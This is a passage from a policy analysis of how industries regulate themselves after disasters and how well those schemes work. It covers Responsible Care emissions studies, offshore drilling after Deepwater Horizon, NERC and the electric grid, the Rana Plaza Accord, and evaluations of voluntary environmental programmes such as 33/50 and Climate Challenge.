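King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants. The other firms served as the comparison group.

King and Lenox weighted releases of 246 chemicals by dividing the pounds released of each by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, the main ingredient of rubbing alcohol. A plant that releases 100 pounds of arsenic therefore scores 100, while one that releases 100,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol scores 20. A simple count of pounds would rank the second plant as worse.

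They then estimated what each plant would normally emit, given its number of employees and line of business that year. The gap between actual and expected emissions measured the plant's relative performance. They averaged these gaps across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, to get the firm's score. A firm improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. The difference was about 0.045 points a year, roughly a twentieth of the typical spread between firms' scores (about 0.8 points). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this clear.

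King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began, this time using each firm's total emissions. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points between 1987–1989 and 1990–1996, while members' rose by only about 2. One explanation they suggest is that the programme led campaigners and regulators to turn their attention to firms outside it, which put those firms under more pressure.

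The finding of slower improvement is uncertain. Members may have differed from other firms in ways the data did not record. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, which removes any lasting differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. But this method estimates the effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The safest conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign that membership made firms cut pollution faster.

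### A second test, with a correction for who joins

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join Responsible Care. A simple comparison of members and non-members will make the programme look worse than it is if firms that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help or deflect criticism, and better than it is if firms that were going to clean up anyway join.

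They used the fact that a company joins as a whole. If Dow joins because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Conditions at a company's other plants can therefore help separate the effect of membership from that of a plant's own circumstances. This works only if improvements at one plant do not make it much cheaper to clean up another. For single-plant companies, they used other predictors of membership, such as whether the company had belonged to the CMA before the programme existed.

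They studied 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001, and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. They also used better data on plant size. King and Lenox had filled gaps in their size data using the yearly changes in output that plants reported to the government, but plants reported these inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

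In their main estimate, membership raised a plant's pollution per employee by about 5 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a 12 per cent increase to a 2 per cent reduction, so even the best case is a small benefit.

Splitting the years into shorter periods produced a more damaging result. Members polluted 7 per cent more than comparable non-members in 1990–1995, and 9 per cent more in both 1990–1992 and 1999–2001. The average plant's pollution per employee was falling by about 6 per cent a year, so an increase of this size would cancel more than a year of progress. These estimates were significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually require, and those for the other periods were smaller and not significant. The results give reason to suspect, but do not prove, that the programme made pollution worse.

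Responsible Care may have reduced pollution at some plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme's estimated effect was better at plants that had initially polluted more, perhaps because those plants had the most to learn from others. But they found a statistically significant reduction at only about 1 per cent of participating plants.

Both studies cover the programme only before certification became compulsory. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's end in 2001. The studies are strong evidence against relying on self-assessment to reduce pollution, but they cannot show whether outside auditors later changed the result.

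### The effect on investors

Responsible Care may have protected the industry's reputation better than it reduced pollution. Barnett and King's study of share prices found that one firm's accident hurt other firms' shares more after Bhopal, but hardly at all once the programme began. If the programme caused that later drop, it gave its members the protection they had wanted, whether or not their plants improved.

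Investors might have believed that members were becoming safer, or that a visible industry programme would keep Congress from passing new rules after each accident. But the first toxic-release figures also became public in the same year that members ratified the programme. With figures for each plant, investors could more easily tell firms apart and had less reason to mark them all down for one firm's accident. The fall in losses is therefore consistent with Responsible Care repairing the industry's reputation, though the right-to-know law may have caused part of the fall.

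Moffet and colleagues report that in Canada, where the programme was strongest, it greatly improved relations with people living near plants but did little for the industry's image among the wider public. In a 1999 survey, the public still rated the industry no better than fair at minimising risks to health and the environment.

### What emissions data miss

Defenders can fairly object that a sudden leak, not routine pollution, killed people at Bhopal. The programme had a separate process safety code for preventing fires, explosions and sudden leaks. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that plant managers may have given this code priority. A plant could improve its valves, alarms and training without reducing its routine emissions.

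The same two economists later studied accidents directly in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013). They again looked at American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and corrected for which firms chose to join. This time they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. Accidents are much rarer than emissions, so the size of the effect is less certain than that figure suggests. The estimate is still the best evidence in the programme's favour, and it concerns the danger that Bhopal had revealed. It also suggests that the early programme was not purely symbolic, even though it had neither outside inspection nor real penalties.

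This difference makes sense if companies act in their own interest. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, kills its workers and makes the news, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Companies therefore have good reason to follow shared advice about preventing explosions even if nobody checks, but less reason to make expensive cuts in pollution unless someone forces them to.

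Defenders also point to Canada's long record under outside verification. According to CIAC figures reported by the Chemical Institute of Canada, members' emissions fell by 88 per cent between 1992 and 2012, from 260,000 tonnes to 31,000, and workplace accidents fell by more than 70 per cent. The industry grew during the 1990s, so falling production does not explain the early drop in emissions.

These figures lack a comparison with similar companies outside the programme. Canada also introduced its own public inventory of pollution in the 1990s, and the government set legal targets for some substances and ran voluntary programmes for others. Moffet and colleagues therefore do not give Responsible Care all the credit. But the officials, environmental advocates and companies they consulted agreed that it had helped to make every member cut emissions, rather than only a few leaders. This modest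 claim is plausible because the association covered more than 90 per cent of the country's chemical capacity and sent outsiders to check on its members.

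## Offshore drilling and the electric grid: disasters that led mainly to law

Three Mile Island and Bhopal each led to a well-known industry scheme, but many disasters lead mainly to new law. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the North American blackout of 2003 are two examples. In both cases an industry organisation gained an important role, but only because government gave it one.

### Policy windows

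The political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential account of sudden policy change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Problems gain public attention, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood shifts, each largely independently of the others. A policy window is the short period when the three come together and change becomes possible. Advocates keep their favourite proposals ready for such a moment, so governments often respond to a new problem with a proposal that predates it.

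Thomas Birkland applied this to disasters in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster affected policy most where an organised group was already pressing for change. Scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress talked mostly about relief. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland cautioned that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it. American states have passed AI laws before any AI catastrophe, so a policy window can also open without a disaster.

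Kingdon and Birkland set out to explain government action, so their theory does not predict whether a policy window will produce a statute, an agency, an industry body or nothing. An industry scheme can also help to prevent a window from opening. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed after the 2010 spill, gave the example of coal ash, a toxic waste. Electric utilities opposed its regulation and offered a voluntary plan, and the federal environmental regulator backed away from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

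### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the well. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over the next 12 weeks.

The government already had a proposal that was almost twenty years old. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) traces it to 1991, when the federal offshore regulator tried to make companies adopt safety management systems. These are written procedures for finding hazards, maintaining equipment, controlling changes and checking the results. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby and the author of many of its technical standards, asked for time to write a standard itself and published one in 1993 as voluntary guidance.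 When the regulator tried again in 2006 and 2009, API replied that the industry had an admirable safety record and that the systems should stay voluntary.

The 2009 draft would have required only four of the standard's 13 elements. In October 2010, six months after the explosion, the regulator required all 13. This closely fits Kingdon's theory, because the disaster mainly overcame opposition to an old idea rather than supplying a new one. The drawback was that the quickest rule to issue was built on a standard that API had written in place of a regulation.

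The Interior Department also split the regulator so that the officials who leased drilling sites no longer oversaw safety. The new safety agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), opened in October 2011. In July 2026 the department merged the leasing and safety agencies again, despite warnings from former investigators that Stevenson (2026) describes in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. The merger order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps the safety rules in force. In it, the department justifies the merger partly on the ground that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed companies' operational failures. But the presidential commission also documented weak federal oversight and recommended an independent safety agency.

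The disaster led to a strict-looking safety rule, but Congress left oil companies' liability unchanged. A company that spilled oil from an offshore well had to pay for the whole clean-up, but the law generally capped its liability for other damages at $75 million. Members of Congress proposed raising the cap to as much as $10 billion or abolishing it. The bills stalled when smaller drilling companies objected that they could not afford the insurance.

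### An INPO for oil

On 25 August 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's president, and Zack Pate, who had led INPO during the Peach Bottom affair, testified to the commission. Ellis said INPO "cannot act as an advocate" for nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, called INPO a great success as a complement to government regulation but not a substitute for it.

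The commission saw good reasons to copy INPO. Oil companies had the money, and after Macondo each had suffered for another company's accident. They also needed federal permission to drill, as reactor operators need a licence to run. The government had more leverage over oil companies than over reactor operators, because it owned the oil and could require participation in a safety body as a condition of its leases.

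The differences worried the commission more. INPO inspected 66 fixed sites with a small number of reactor designs, whereas drilling rigs move between wells and geological formations, and their owners range from global companies to small independents. Companies might not let rivals' engineers see their technology, and they feared antitrust claims. But the commission noted, citing Rees, that nuclear utilities had behaved like "independent baronies" before Three Mile Island. The accident may have created some of the unity that people now credit for INPO's success.

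In January 2011 the commission recommended that oil companies create a private safety institute to write standards and enforce them through regular audits, penalties and rewards. Companies would report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. An outsider would evaluate the institute after five years, and if it had improved safety, the regulator might make membership compulsory. The commission insisted that the institute stand apart from API, whose record of lobbying against safety rules would destroy the institute's credibility.

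API rejected the commission's premise. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes API's director for exploration and production, who accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry" because of one accident. INPO's founders had believed the opposite, that one company's accident was a problem for every company. Two months after the director's criticism, API set up the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units.

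### The Center and the four tests

Offshore companies must follow certain standards because the government requires it. The Center's own good-practice documents are mostly advice, though BSEE has written several on auditing into its rules. Membership is compulsory only for API members that operate offshore. In March 2021 the Center had 18 members, 11 of them operators, in a region with about 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors. It later cut its fee to a nominal sum and attracted some smaller companies. Members accounted for 78 per cent of offshore activity in 2024, but according to the specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy, only two drilling contractors had joined, and they did not include Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon.

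The Center has achieved most in inspection. At first, companies could use their own staff to audit their safety systems, and the reports varied so much that BSEE could not judge how well many of the systems worked. The Center wrote standards for auditors and began accrediting audit firms in 2012. A 2013 rule required companies to use accredited auditors from June 2015, and BSEE chose the Center to accredit them. The next round of reports was much more consistent.

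However, unlike INPO, which inspects reactors, the Center does not inspect rigs itself. Delimatsis and colleagues add that the rules contain no safeguard against conflicts of interest between an audit firm and the company it audits. The scheme exists because of an accident on a drilling rig, yet BSEE (2024) analysed 50 audits from late 2020 to late 2023 and found that the typical working drilling rig had not been audited in several years, "if at all".

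BSEE imposes the penalties, mostly for late paperwork. In November 2013, for example, it cited 12 companies over missing or unfinished audits and ordered five of them to stop work. The Center exerts little pressure of its own. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) notes that, unlike at INPO, chief executives do not meet there to press one another to improve.

Evidence of improvement is mixed. In the same 50 audits, BSEE found that companies had improved on 12 of the 17 elements the rules then required. The other five, which include hazard analysis, equipment maintenance and the control of changes, had also caused most of the problems in earlier rounds of audits. Many companies responded to the auditors by correcting a document or restocking protective equipment without fixing the underlying fault. BSEE called this "stalled progress" and noted that safety and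 environmental measures had levelled off or, in some cases, worsened.

Holmes, the Center's director, says its programme for sharing lessons from accidents has measurably improved safety. The Center's own figures are a poor basis for judging this claim. Bud's Offshore Energy compared them with the regulator's and found that the Center had counted only three of the 12 work-related deaths offshore between 2020 and 2024, mainly because many victims worked for non-members. The National Academies committee concluded that neither the Center's data nor the government's could show whether the risk of a major accident had risen or fallen.

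By these tests the Center is a useful part of a government scheme, not a substantive self-regulator. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that even the whole scheme did not put enough responsibility on companies to reduce risk.

### Why the Center did not become another INPO

The most obvious difference is independence. API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews what it publishes. The National Academies committee noted in the Center's defence that it belongs to API's technical side, which is separate from the lobbyists, and saves money by sharing API's administration. But an earlier National Academies panel, in *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, had repeated the call for a body with no advocacy role and suggested making the Center independent.

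Independence alone would not have given the Center INPO's influence. A reactor operator that left INPO would risk its insurance, whereas an oil company can stay out of the Center and keep drilling. The government could have required membership through its leases but has not. Fear of lawsuits also discourages oil companies from sharing information about their failures.

The offshore industry also faced a weaker threat than nuclear utilities, which feared that another accident would close their reactors for good. The government halted deepwater drilling after Macondo but lifted the ban within months, and the commission wrote that the country could not realistically give up offshore oil soon.

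Oil companies could cooperate when their permits depended on it. Nobody had been ready to seal a well a mile under water, and in July 2010, days after BP stopped the flow, four of the largest companies committed $1 billion to a joint venture, the Marine Well Containment Company, to build the equipment. A second group formed around Helix, a contractor that had helped at Macondo. To get a drilling permit, a company must show that it can contain a blowout, and BSEE accepts the services of either group as proof. Both groups still existed when the National Academies committee reported in 2023. The companies built together what they needed to resume drilling, which did not include an inspectorate with power over them.

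### The electric grid

A blackout led electric utilities to found an industry body decades before the grid had enforceable rules. On 9 November 1965, a badly set relay near Niagara Falls disconnected a heavily loaded power line. The current shifted to neighbouring lines, which overloaded and disconnected in turn, and within minutes about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power. Federal officials proposed a reliability law, which did not pass, but in 1968 the utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

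NERC wrote operating standards and relied on peer pressure to get utilities to follow them. This was easier while utilities were neighbouring monopolies that seldom competed. In the 1990s Congress and federal regulators opened the wholesale market, and a utility that held back spare capacity for everyone's benefit could now lose sales to a rival. Two large blackouts hit the western states in 1996. By 1998 a NERC-appointed panel and a federal task force had both called for compulsory standards, but the necessary legislation stalled in Congress.

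On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not cut back. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not notice the problem in time, and the blackout spread to about 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine it. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory.

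Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. It gave the job to the industry's existing association, NERC, rather than to a government agency. NERC writes and enforces the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can request new ones. The standards became binding in the United States in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Christopher Covino proposes the same division of labour for AI developers, but concedes that the grid's arrangement took decades to develop.

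NERC now has binding standards, outside audits and penalties, so it passes the first three tests, though only with the help of a statute. Improvement is harder to show because blackouts as large as the one in 2003 are rare. The model also has a limit, which Texas exposed. The industry votes on NERC's draft standards, so the power to enforce them is of little use against a danger that the industry has not agreed to regulate. After a cold spell cut off power in Texas in 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended that generating companies protect their plants against freezing, but the guidance remained voluntary. In February 2021 another freeze disabled power plants and gas supplies across the state. Millions of homes lost electricity, officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, and compulsory winter standards followed.

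### Rana Plaza and other cases

The garment industry created a body that had strong powers but no statutory backing. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers making clothes for Western brands. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside.

Within a month, dozens of brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global trade unions. More than 200 eventually joined. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published the results. The brands had to help make repairs affordable and to stop buying from any factory that refused to carry them out. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and one brand settled for $2.3 million.

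The Accord meets the tests for standards, inspection and penalties better than most industry schemes, but it is an unusual form of self-regulation because the brands were mainly policing their suppliers and unions had half the seats on the governing committee. By 2018 factories had fixed more than 80 per cent of the hazards that the Accord's inspectors first found. This evidence of improvement is less clear than it looks, because a rival scheme of mostly North American companies reported comparable progress without giving unions the same right to arbitration.

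The table sets these cases beside the two from earlier sections and two older American ones. The laws are American except for Rana Plaza.

| Disaster | Harm | First major law or rule | First industry body or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | None of note |
| Northeast blackout, 1965 | 30 million people without power | None; the reliability bill failed | National Electric Reliability Council, 1968 |
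| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Half a reactor core melted; no known deaths | Emergency-planning rules, 1980 | INPO, 1979 |
| Bhopal, 1984 | At least 2,500 deaths | Right-to-know law, 1986 | Responsible Care: compulsory in Canada by 1985, adopted in the US in 1988 |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil spilled | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Marine Spill Response Corporation, 1990 |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | 50 million people without power | Energy Policy Act, 2005 | None new; the law gave NERC its powers |
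| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths; over 4 million barrels of oil spilled | Safety management rule, October 2010 | Marine Well Containment Company, July 2010; Center for Offshore Safety, 2011 |
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | More than 1,100 deaths | Labour law amendments, July 2013 | Accord, May 2013 |

The elixir's maker had dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing whether it was safe. Federal inspectors could seize it only because it was mislabeled, since a product called an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one had none. A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed it with a new requirement that companies show a drug is safe before selling it.

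Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. In response, Congress passed an act that required new tankers to have double hulls. The industry set up a new body that cleaned up spills but did not police tanker safety.

### What the cases have in common

The amount of harm does not predict the kind of response. Three Mile Island killed nobody and led to the strongest voluntary body in the table, while the elixir killed more than 100 people and led only to a law. But eight famous disasters are not a fair sample, because people tend to forget disasters that changed nothing.

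The most common factor is a ready proposal. Versions of the drug law, the oil-spill law, the offshore safety rule and compulsory grid standards all existed before the disasters that brought them into force. Unions had also drafted an early version of the Accord after previous factory fires, and two companies had signed it in 2012. These cases give good support to the idea that a ready proposal shapes the response to a disaster, but they do not show that a proposal is enough. In 2010 the oil industry had INPO's example, its leaders' testimony and a presidential commission's detailed plan, and still chose something weaker.

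The effect of an existing regulator is less clear. Where an agency could act quickly, as in offshore drilling, much of the response was government rules. Private arrangements had more room to develop where no agency had clear authority, as on the grid in 1965, or where the state was weak, as in Bangladesh. But the nuclear industry had one of the strongest regulators and still created INPO, so a capable regulator does not prevent serious self-regulation and may help it.

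The evidence that industry unity makes self-regulation effective is weaker than accounts of INPO suggest. Nuclear utilities were divided until the Three Mile Island accident gave them a reason to cooperate, and oil companies built containment equipment together. Utilities were united enough to found NERC in 1968, but their unity did not make them obey its standards.

The strong bodies differ from the weak ones most clearly in that firms lose business by ignoring them. Utilities that ignored INPO eventually risked their insurance and reactor licences, factories that ignored the Accord risked losing the brands' orders, and NERC gained influence over utilities only when Congress attached fines to its standards. The Exxon Valdez case shows the difference within one organisation. The Oil Pollution Act made tanker owners arrange clean-up services in advance, and the Marine Spill Response Corporation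 still provides them. The industry had also promised research into better clean-up methods, but no law required it, and the commission found that companies soon forgot about it. INPO's first year is the one important exception to this pattern, since nearly all the utilities joined before the link to insurance existed.

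## Voluntary environmental programmes that no disaster prompted

Since about 1990, governments and trade associations have launched hundreds of programmes that ask companies to cut pollution or save energy when no law requires it. Most did not follow a disaster, and economists have measured the results of several by comparing companies that joined with those that didn't. These studies are the largest body of quantitative evidence on what voluntary schemes achieve without a crisis to prompt them. If such schemes nearly always fail, that lends some support to the claim that self-regulation needs a disaster.

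In many of the programmes, a government agency wrote the terms and invited companies to accept them, so they are not self-regulation in the strict sense. Most programmes also left too little data to evaluate them. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require companies to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring.

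### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its first voluntary programme in 1991. The agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. To join, a company wrote to the EPA and promised a reduction of any size. It received a certificate of appreciation and faced no penalty if it broke the promise or dropped out.

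Only 13 per cent of the companies that the EPA approached agreed to take part. Even so, the country met both goals a year early, and by 1995 releases had fallen by 55 per cent. Harrison shows that the programme could have caused only a little of this fall, though many people, including EPA officials, cited it as proof that voluntary programmes work.

| What the figure counts | Reduction by 1995 |
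|---|---|
| All companies, from 1988 | 55% |
| All companies, from 1990 | 47% |
| Participants' share of the fall since 1990 | 32% |
| Participants' cuts beyond what non-participants managed | 11% |

The EPA measured the reduction from 1988, so more than a quarter of it came before the programme existed. Companies that never joined made part of the later reduction. Participants would presumably have made some cuts without the programme, and the non-participants' cuts give a rough estimate of how much. From 1990 to 1995 participants cut their releases by 55 per cent and non-participants by 36 per cent, a gap of 19 percentage points. Participants had produced about 58 per cent of the 1990 total, so their extra cuts reduced that total by about 11 per cent.

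Harrison treats 11 per cent as an upper limit. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Those two account for 27 per cent of the reduction after 1990.

A similar Canadian programme, launched in 1994, let each participant choose its own starting year from 1988 onwards. Participants reported a 67 per cent reduction by 1998, about half of which they had made before the launch.

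### How self-selection misleads

Companies choose whether to join, and those that were going to improve anyway have the most to gain from a certificate. Suppose 40 of an industry's 100 equal-sized firms have already ordered cleaner equipment that will halve their emissions, and the other 60 will cut theirs by 20 per cent as old machines wear out. A programme then opens that only hands out certificates. Thirty of the firms with new equipment join, and so do ten of the others.

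The 40 members then cut their emissions by an average of 42.5 per cent, and the 60 outsiders by 25 per cent. In a simple comparison, the programme would appear to have reduced members' emissions by an extra 17.5 percentage points, although it had no effect. Comparing each firm's emissions with its own past emissions would not correct the error, because the new equipment arrives after the firm has joined.

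One remedy is to compare each member with an outsider that was just as likely to join. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, did this for Climate Wise, an EPA programme in which industrial companies pledged to reduce greenhouse gases. They linked the membership list to confidential census records and identified 2,311 member plants. They estimated how likely each plant was to join from its size, growth, energy costs, industry and region. They then paired each member plant with the outside plant whose likelihood was closest and compared the change in their energy bills. Matching corrects only for differences that appear in the records. In the example above, it would work if the researchers could see the equipment orders.

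To account for hidden differences as well, Morgenstern and colleagues looked for something that affected joining but not emissions, much as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did in their study of Responsible Care. They tried distance to the nearest EPA regional office, since a nearby plant might hear more about the programme but would not emit less just because it was nearby. They also tried local membership of an environmental group. Neither predicted joining well, and the results were implausible. The programme's estimated effect on electricity costs ranged from a 76 per cent fall to an 82 per cent rise, depending on the year plants joined. The researchers trusted the matched pairs more. These showed no significant effect on fuel costs and a rise of 3 to 5 per cent in electricity costs that disappeared after two years.

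### Corrected estimates of 33/50

Better methods have not settled the argument about 33/50. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon as probably the best in the field. To account for self-selection, it modelled firms' decisions to join as well as their later releases, and it found that the programme significantly reduced releases. But it also credited the programme with legally required reductions in the two ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2006 Gamper-Rabindran repeated the analysis without those chemicals and found that in the chemical industry, which had the most participants, membership was associated with higher releases.

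Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, looked at individual plants, whereas the EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants had made a pledge. Across all participating companies, plants with their own pledge cut releases by 52.3 per cent and the other plants by 39.5 per cent. After correcting for which companies and plants had signed up, the main analysis of 2,034 plants at 197 publicly traded companies found no significant effect.

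That comparison could miss a real benefit, because a company that joined might have made all its plants cleaner, leaving no gap between those with a pledge and those without. Bi and Khanna (2012) also used plant-level data but included plants whose parent companies had stayed out. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of that work found a significant reduction. The programme may have had a modest effect or none, but no careful study supports anything near 55 per cent.

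### Climate Challenge

Climate Challenge was closer to self-regulation, because the electric utilities' trade associations negotiated it with the US Department of Energy, hoping to make rules on greenhouse gases unnecessary. Each utility set its own target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. Utilities could miss their targets or leave the programme without penalty.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000 at 132 large utilities, which together generated 61 per cent of American utilities' electricity. After correcting for which utilities had joined, it found that participants as a group did no better than non-participants. Eric Welch and colleagues had earlier studied the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains and also found no effect in the programme's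 first years.

The average hid a difference between early and late joiners. Utilities that signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995 reduced their emissions more than non-participants did, but those that signed later did not. The early joiners had helped to write the terms, had closer ties to the main trade association and faced more political pressure in their home states. They had also spent more on pollution controls before the programme began, so the difference between the two groups' results depends heavily on the correction for self-selection and is less secure than the finding of no overall effect.

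Latecomers still had reason to join and do nothing. Late in 1995 a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly for failing to join, so signing protected a utility from criticism. By October 1996 the Department of Energy was announcing that members' pledges amounted to almost half of the cuts the United States had promised in 1992, so one more inactive member would hardly be noticed. Sincere founders cannot keep a scheme effective if anyone can join later and do nothing.

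### Sustainable Slopes and ISO 14001

The American ski industry's trade association launched Sustainable Slopes in 2000, with federal and state agencies as partners. Resorts that sign its charter promise to follow good environmental practice. Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, found that participating resorts in the western states tended to have lower environmental ratings than non-participating ones. They attributed this to the programme's lack of specific standards, outside oversight and penalties for poor performance.

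According to High Country News' *Ski areas' green image not backed by action*, the ratings came from conservation groups, which graded resorts from A to F partly on the damage that new building did to forests, wetlands and wildlife. The charter did not cover property development, so the grades partly reflected something the resorts had not promised to change. A poor grade also does not show that the programme made a resort worse, since resorts with a bad reputation had more reason to join. The trade association, NSAA, replied that at least 71 resorts supported a climate bill and that many bought renewable energy, but this did not answer the complaint that nobody checked. Membership has grown from 177 resorts at the time of that dispute to more than 200, according to NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes*.

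The company that runs the Aspen resorts adopted a stricter scheme, ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A certified company must write its own environmental policy and targets, keep records, and let outside auditors check that it follows its procedures. The standard does not limit how much a company may pollute.

ISO 14001 has better results than the programmes without audits. A 1997 study of Mexican firms by Susmita Dasgupta and colleagues found that those using the standard's practices obeyed environmental law more often, although the firms supplied the data. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined about 3,700 American plants in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that certification improved compliance with clean-air rules. In a companion paper, they found that certified plants also reduced toxic emissions faster than others. Both papers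 corrected for self-selection. These results suggest that outside audits can help even when, as with ISO 14001, the auditors' reports stay private and the penalties are weak.

### Typical effects

Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, summarise *Reality Check* (2007), a volume they edited on seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They conclude that such programmes probably reduce pollution by no more than 5 per cent compared with what would have happened without them. Their longer summary for Resources for the Future, *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, reports effects ranging from zero to 28 per cent, with 33/50 far above the rest. The energy and climate programmes all had effects below 10 per cent.

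German industry's declaration on global warming was among the weakest of these programmes. In 1995 industry associations promised to cut fuel use by up to 20 per cent by 2005, at first without any government incentive or threat. They had met most of the promises by 2000, which suggests the targets were easy. Only the cement industry had records long enough for a proper test, and its fuel efficiency improved no faster than it had over the previous two decades.

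Denmark had one of the strongest programmes. From 1996 it taxed carbon dioxide but refunded almost all of the tax to energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement. A company had to complete a verified energy audit and carry out every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough. If it did not, it had to repay the whole refund. Studies estimated a reduction of 2 to 8 per cent, though the higher figure comes from a small sample.

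The gap between the German and Danish results is only a few percentage points. Morgenstern and Pizer found that stronger incentives had a clearer effect on how many companies joined than on how much each one cut. A government can therefore get more from a voluntary programme by rewarding members, mainly because more companies join.

### Audits and expulsion

Research on trade associations gives more direct evidence about expulsion. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports a comparison of four associations' programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirty firms had a history of expelling non-compliant members. Expulsion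 may explain the difference, but Lenox calls this speculation because there were only four programmes to compare.

The American chemical distributors, who store and deliver chemicals that others make, went furthest. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how their association moved from self-assessment in 1992 to compulsory visits by an outside auditor, which members approved in 1998. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing an earlier review of their written policies, and nine more for refusing the visits. By April 2000 the auditor had completed more than 120 visits and told three companies to correct their systems and pay for another visit.

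Distributors accepted this because their suppliers were already inspecting them. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check their distributors, so a distributor with many suppliers faced many different inspections. A single audit was less trouble, and a distributor with a bad result could lose its suppliers. Nash found no study of whether the distributors' safety or pollution record improved, so the scheme passes the tests for inspection and penalties but not yet the test for measured improvement.

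Other research also points to weak obligations. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine evaluations published between 1999 and 2007. In Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall links the disappointing results to undemanding goals and to companies that took credit without meeting those goals.

A voluntary programme can have a small effect without audits. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih also studied a federal register in which companies reported their own greenhouse gas reductions. Manufacturers that took part spent 4 to 8 per cent less on electricity than matched manufacturers that did not, and the difference lasted at least three years. Saving electricity also saves money, so these companies needed less persuasion than a company that has to pay for a pollution filter.

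### Would a disaster have made the difference?

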